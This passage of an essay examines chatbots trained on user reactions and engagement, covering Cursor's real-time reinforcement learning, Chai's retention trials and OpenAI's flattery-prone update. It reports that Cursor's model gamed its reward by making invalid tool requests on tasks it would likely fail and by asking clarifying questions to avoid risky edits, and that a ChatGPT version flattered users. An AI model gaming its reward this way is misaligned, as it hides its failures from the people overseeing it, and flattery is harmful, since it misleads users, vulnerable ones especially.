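Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, updates its model far more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns developers' reactions into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. The model therefore learns almost entirely from reactions to its recent work. Before each release, automatic tests check that it has not become worse at coding.

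In Cursor's A/B test, 2.28% more of the coding assistant's edits stayed in developers' code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Keeping an edit is more direct evidence of its usefulness than a thumbs-up, because the developer presumably has a use for the code, though the code may contain an unnoticed error. The assistant also responded 10.3% faster. Irvine and colleagues found that one extra second of delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3%, so the faster responses may explain part of Cursor's improvement.

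The model also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. It also learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Meta's thumbs-up classifiers had the opposite fault of undervaluing clarifying questions.

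Jackson and colleagues fixed both problems by changing the reward. They argue that gaming the reward is harder to get away with in live use, because people trying to finish a task notice when the model fails them. This is convincing when the model never delivers an edit, but much less so for flattery. The people in OpenAI's test apparently liked being flattered, so faster updates would only have taught ChatGPT to flatter them sooner.

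Longer tests can reveal some effects that short ones miss. In Chai's trial, the retention gains kept growing over the 30 days, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time. But a month-long test requires the same users to stay on the same version, which is impossible if every version lasts five hours. A company could instead keep a small random group on an old version for several months and compare it with everyone else. That would measure the combined effect of many updates, but not the effect of each one.

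A long test still has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's test users were already returning more often, so measuring the same thing for longer might have made the update look even better. The warning came from people who had talked to the model and knew what to look for. Their judgement is hard to quantify, and it was of little use until OpenAI was willing to stop a release because of it.

### Engagement as a measure of value

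Irvine and colleagues make the most direct case for engagement. A social chatbot is meant to entertain, and people who enjoy it will talk for longer and come back. Outside raters are expensive and can't easily judge whether somebody else's conversation was fun. Retention can also be measured for every user, whereas only a few users react to messages with hearts.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for a general assistant. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. The argument has some merit, since a person who gets wrong answers about hotels will probably try another service. Respect for users' choices also supports it. When OpenAI's staff argued over companion chatbots in 2020, some held that adults should be free to do what they wanted. After the release of GPT-5, some users complained that it was colder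 and that they had lost a friend.

The trials weaken the argument in two ways. In Chai's results, the version with the longest conversations had the lowest retention of the three, so a company that wants to maximise engagement has to decide which kind it values. In the GPT-4o test, retention reportedly rose along with flattery, so people may return to a chatbot because it tells them what they want to hear as well as because it helps them.

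A more serious problem with engagement as a measure is that the heaviest users may be the ones doing worst. OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some people at OpenAI also considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. But whichever way the causation runs, a product can look more successful because of heavy use by people who are doing badly.

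An ordinary A/B test would barely register harm to users with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of either, or about seven people in a test group of 10,000. If a new version doubled the time those seven spent with the chatbot, the group's average would barely rise, and the rise would count as an improvement. Finding such harm requires searching the conversations for it, which OpenAI was not yet doing in the spring of 2025.

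How much engagement should count depends on what the chatbot is for. If it plays fictional characters, retention over a month is a reasonable measure of enjoyment, as long as the company also looks for users who are being harmed. Engagement is a much weaker measure for a chatbot that gives advice, because bad advice can be pleasant to receive and its harm may appear only later. A hotel company has even less reason to rely on engagement, since a traveller who settles a booking in three turns may not need the chatbot again until the next holiday.

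Commercial pressure makes it hard for a company to set engagement aside as a goal, even after seeing the faults of that goal. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.
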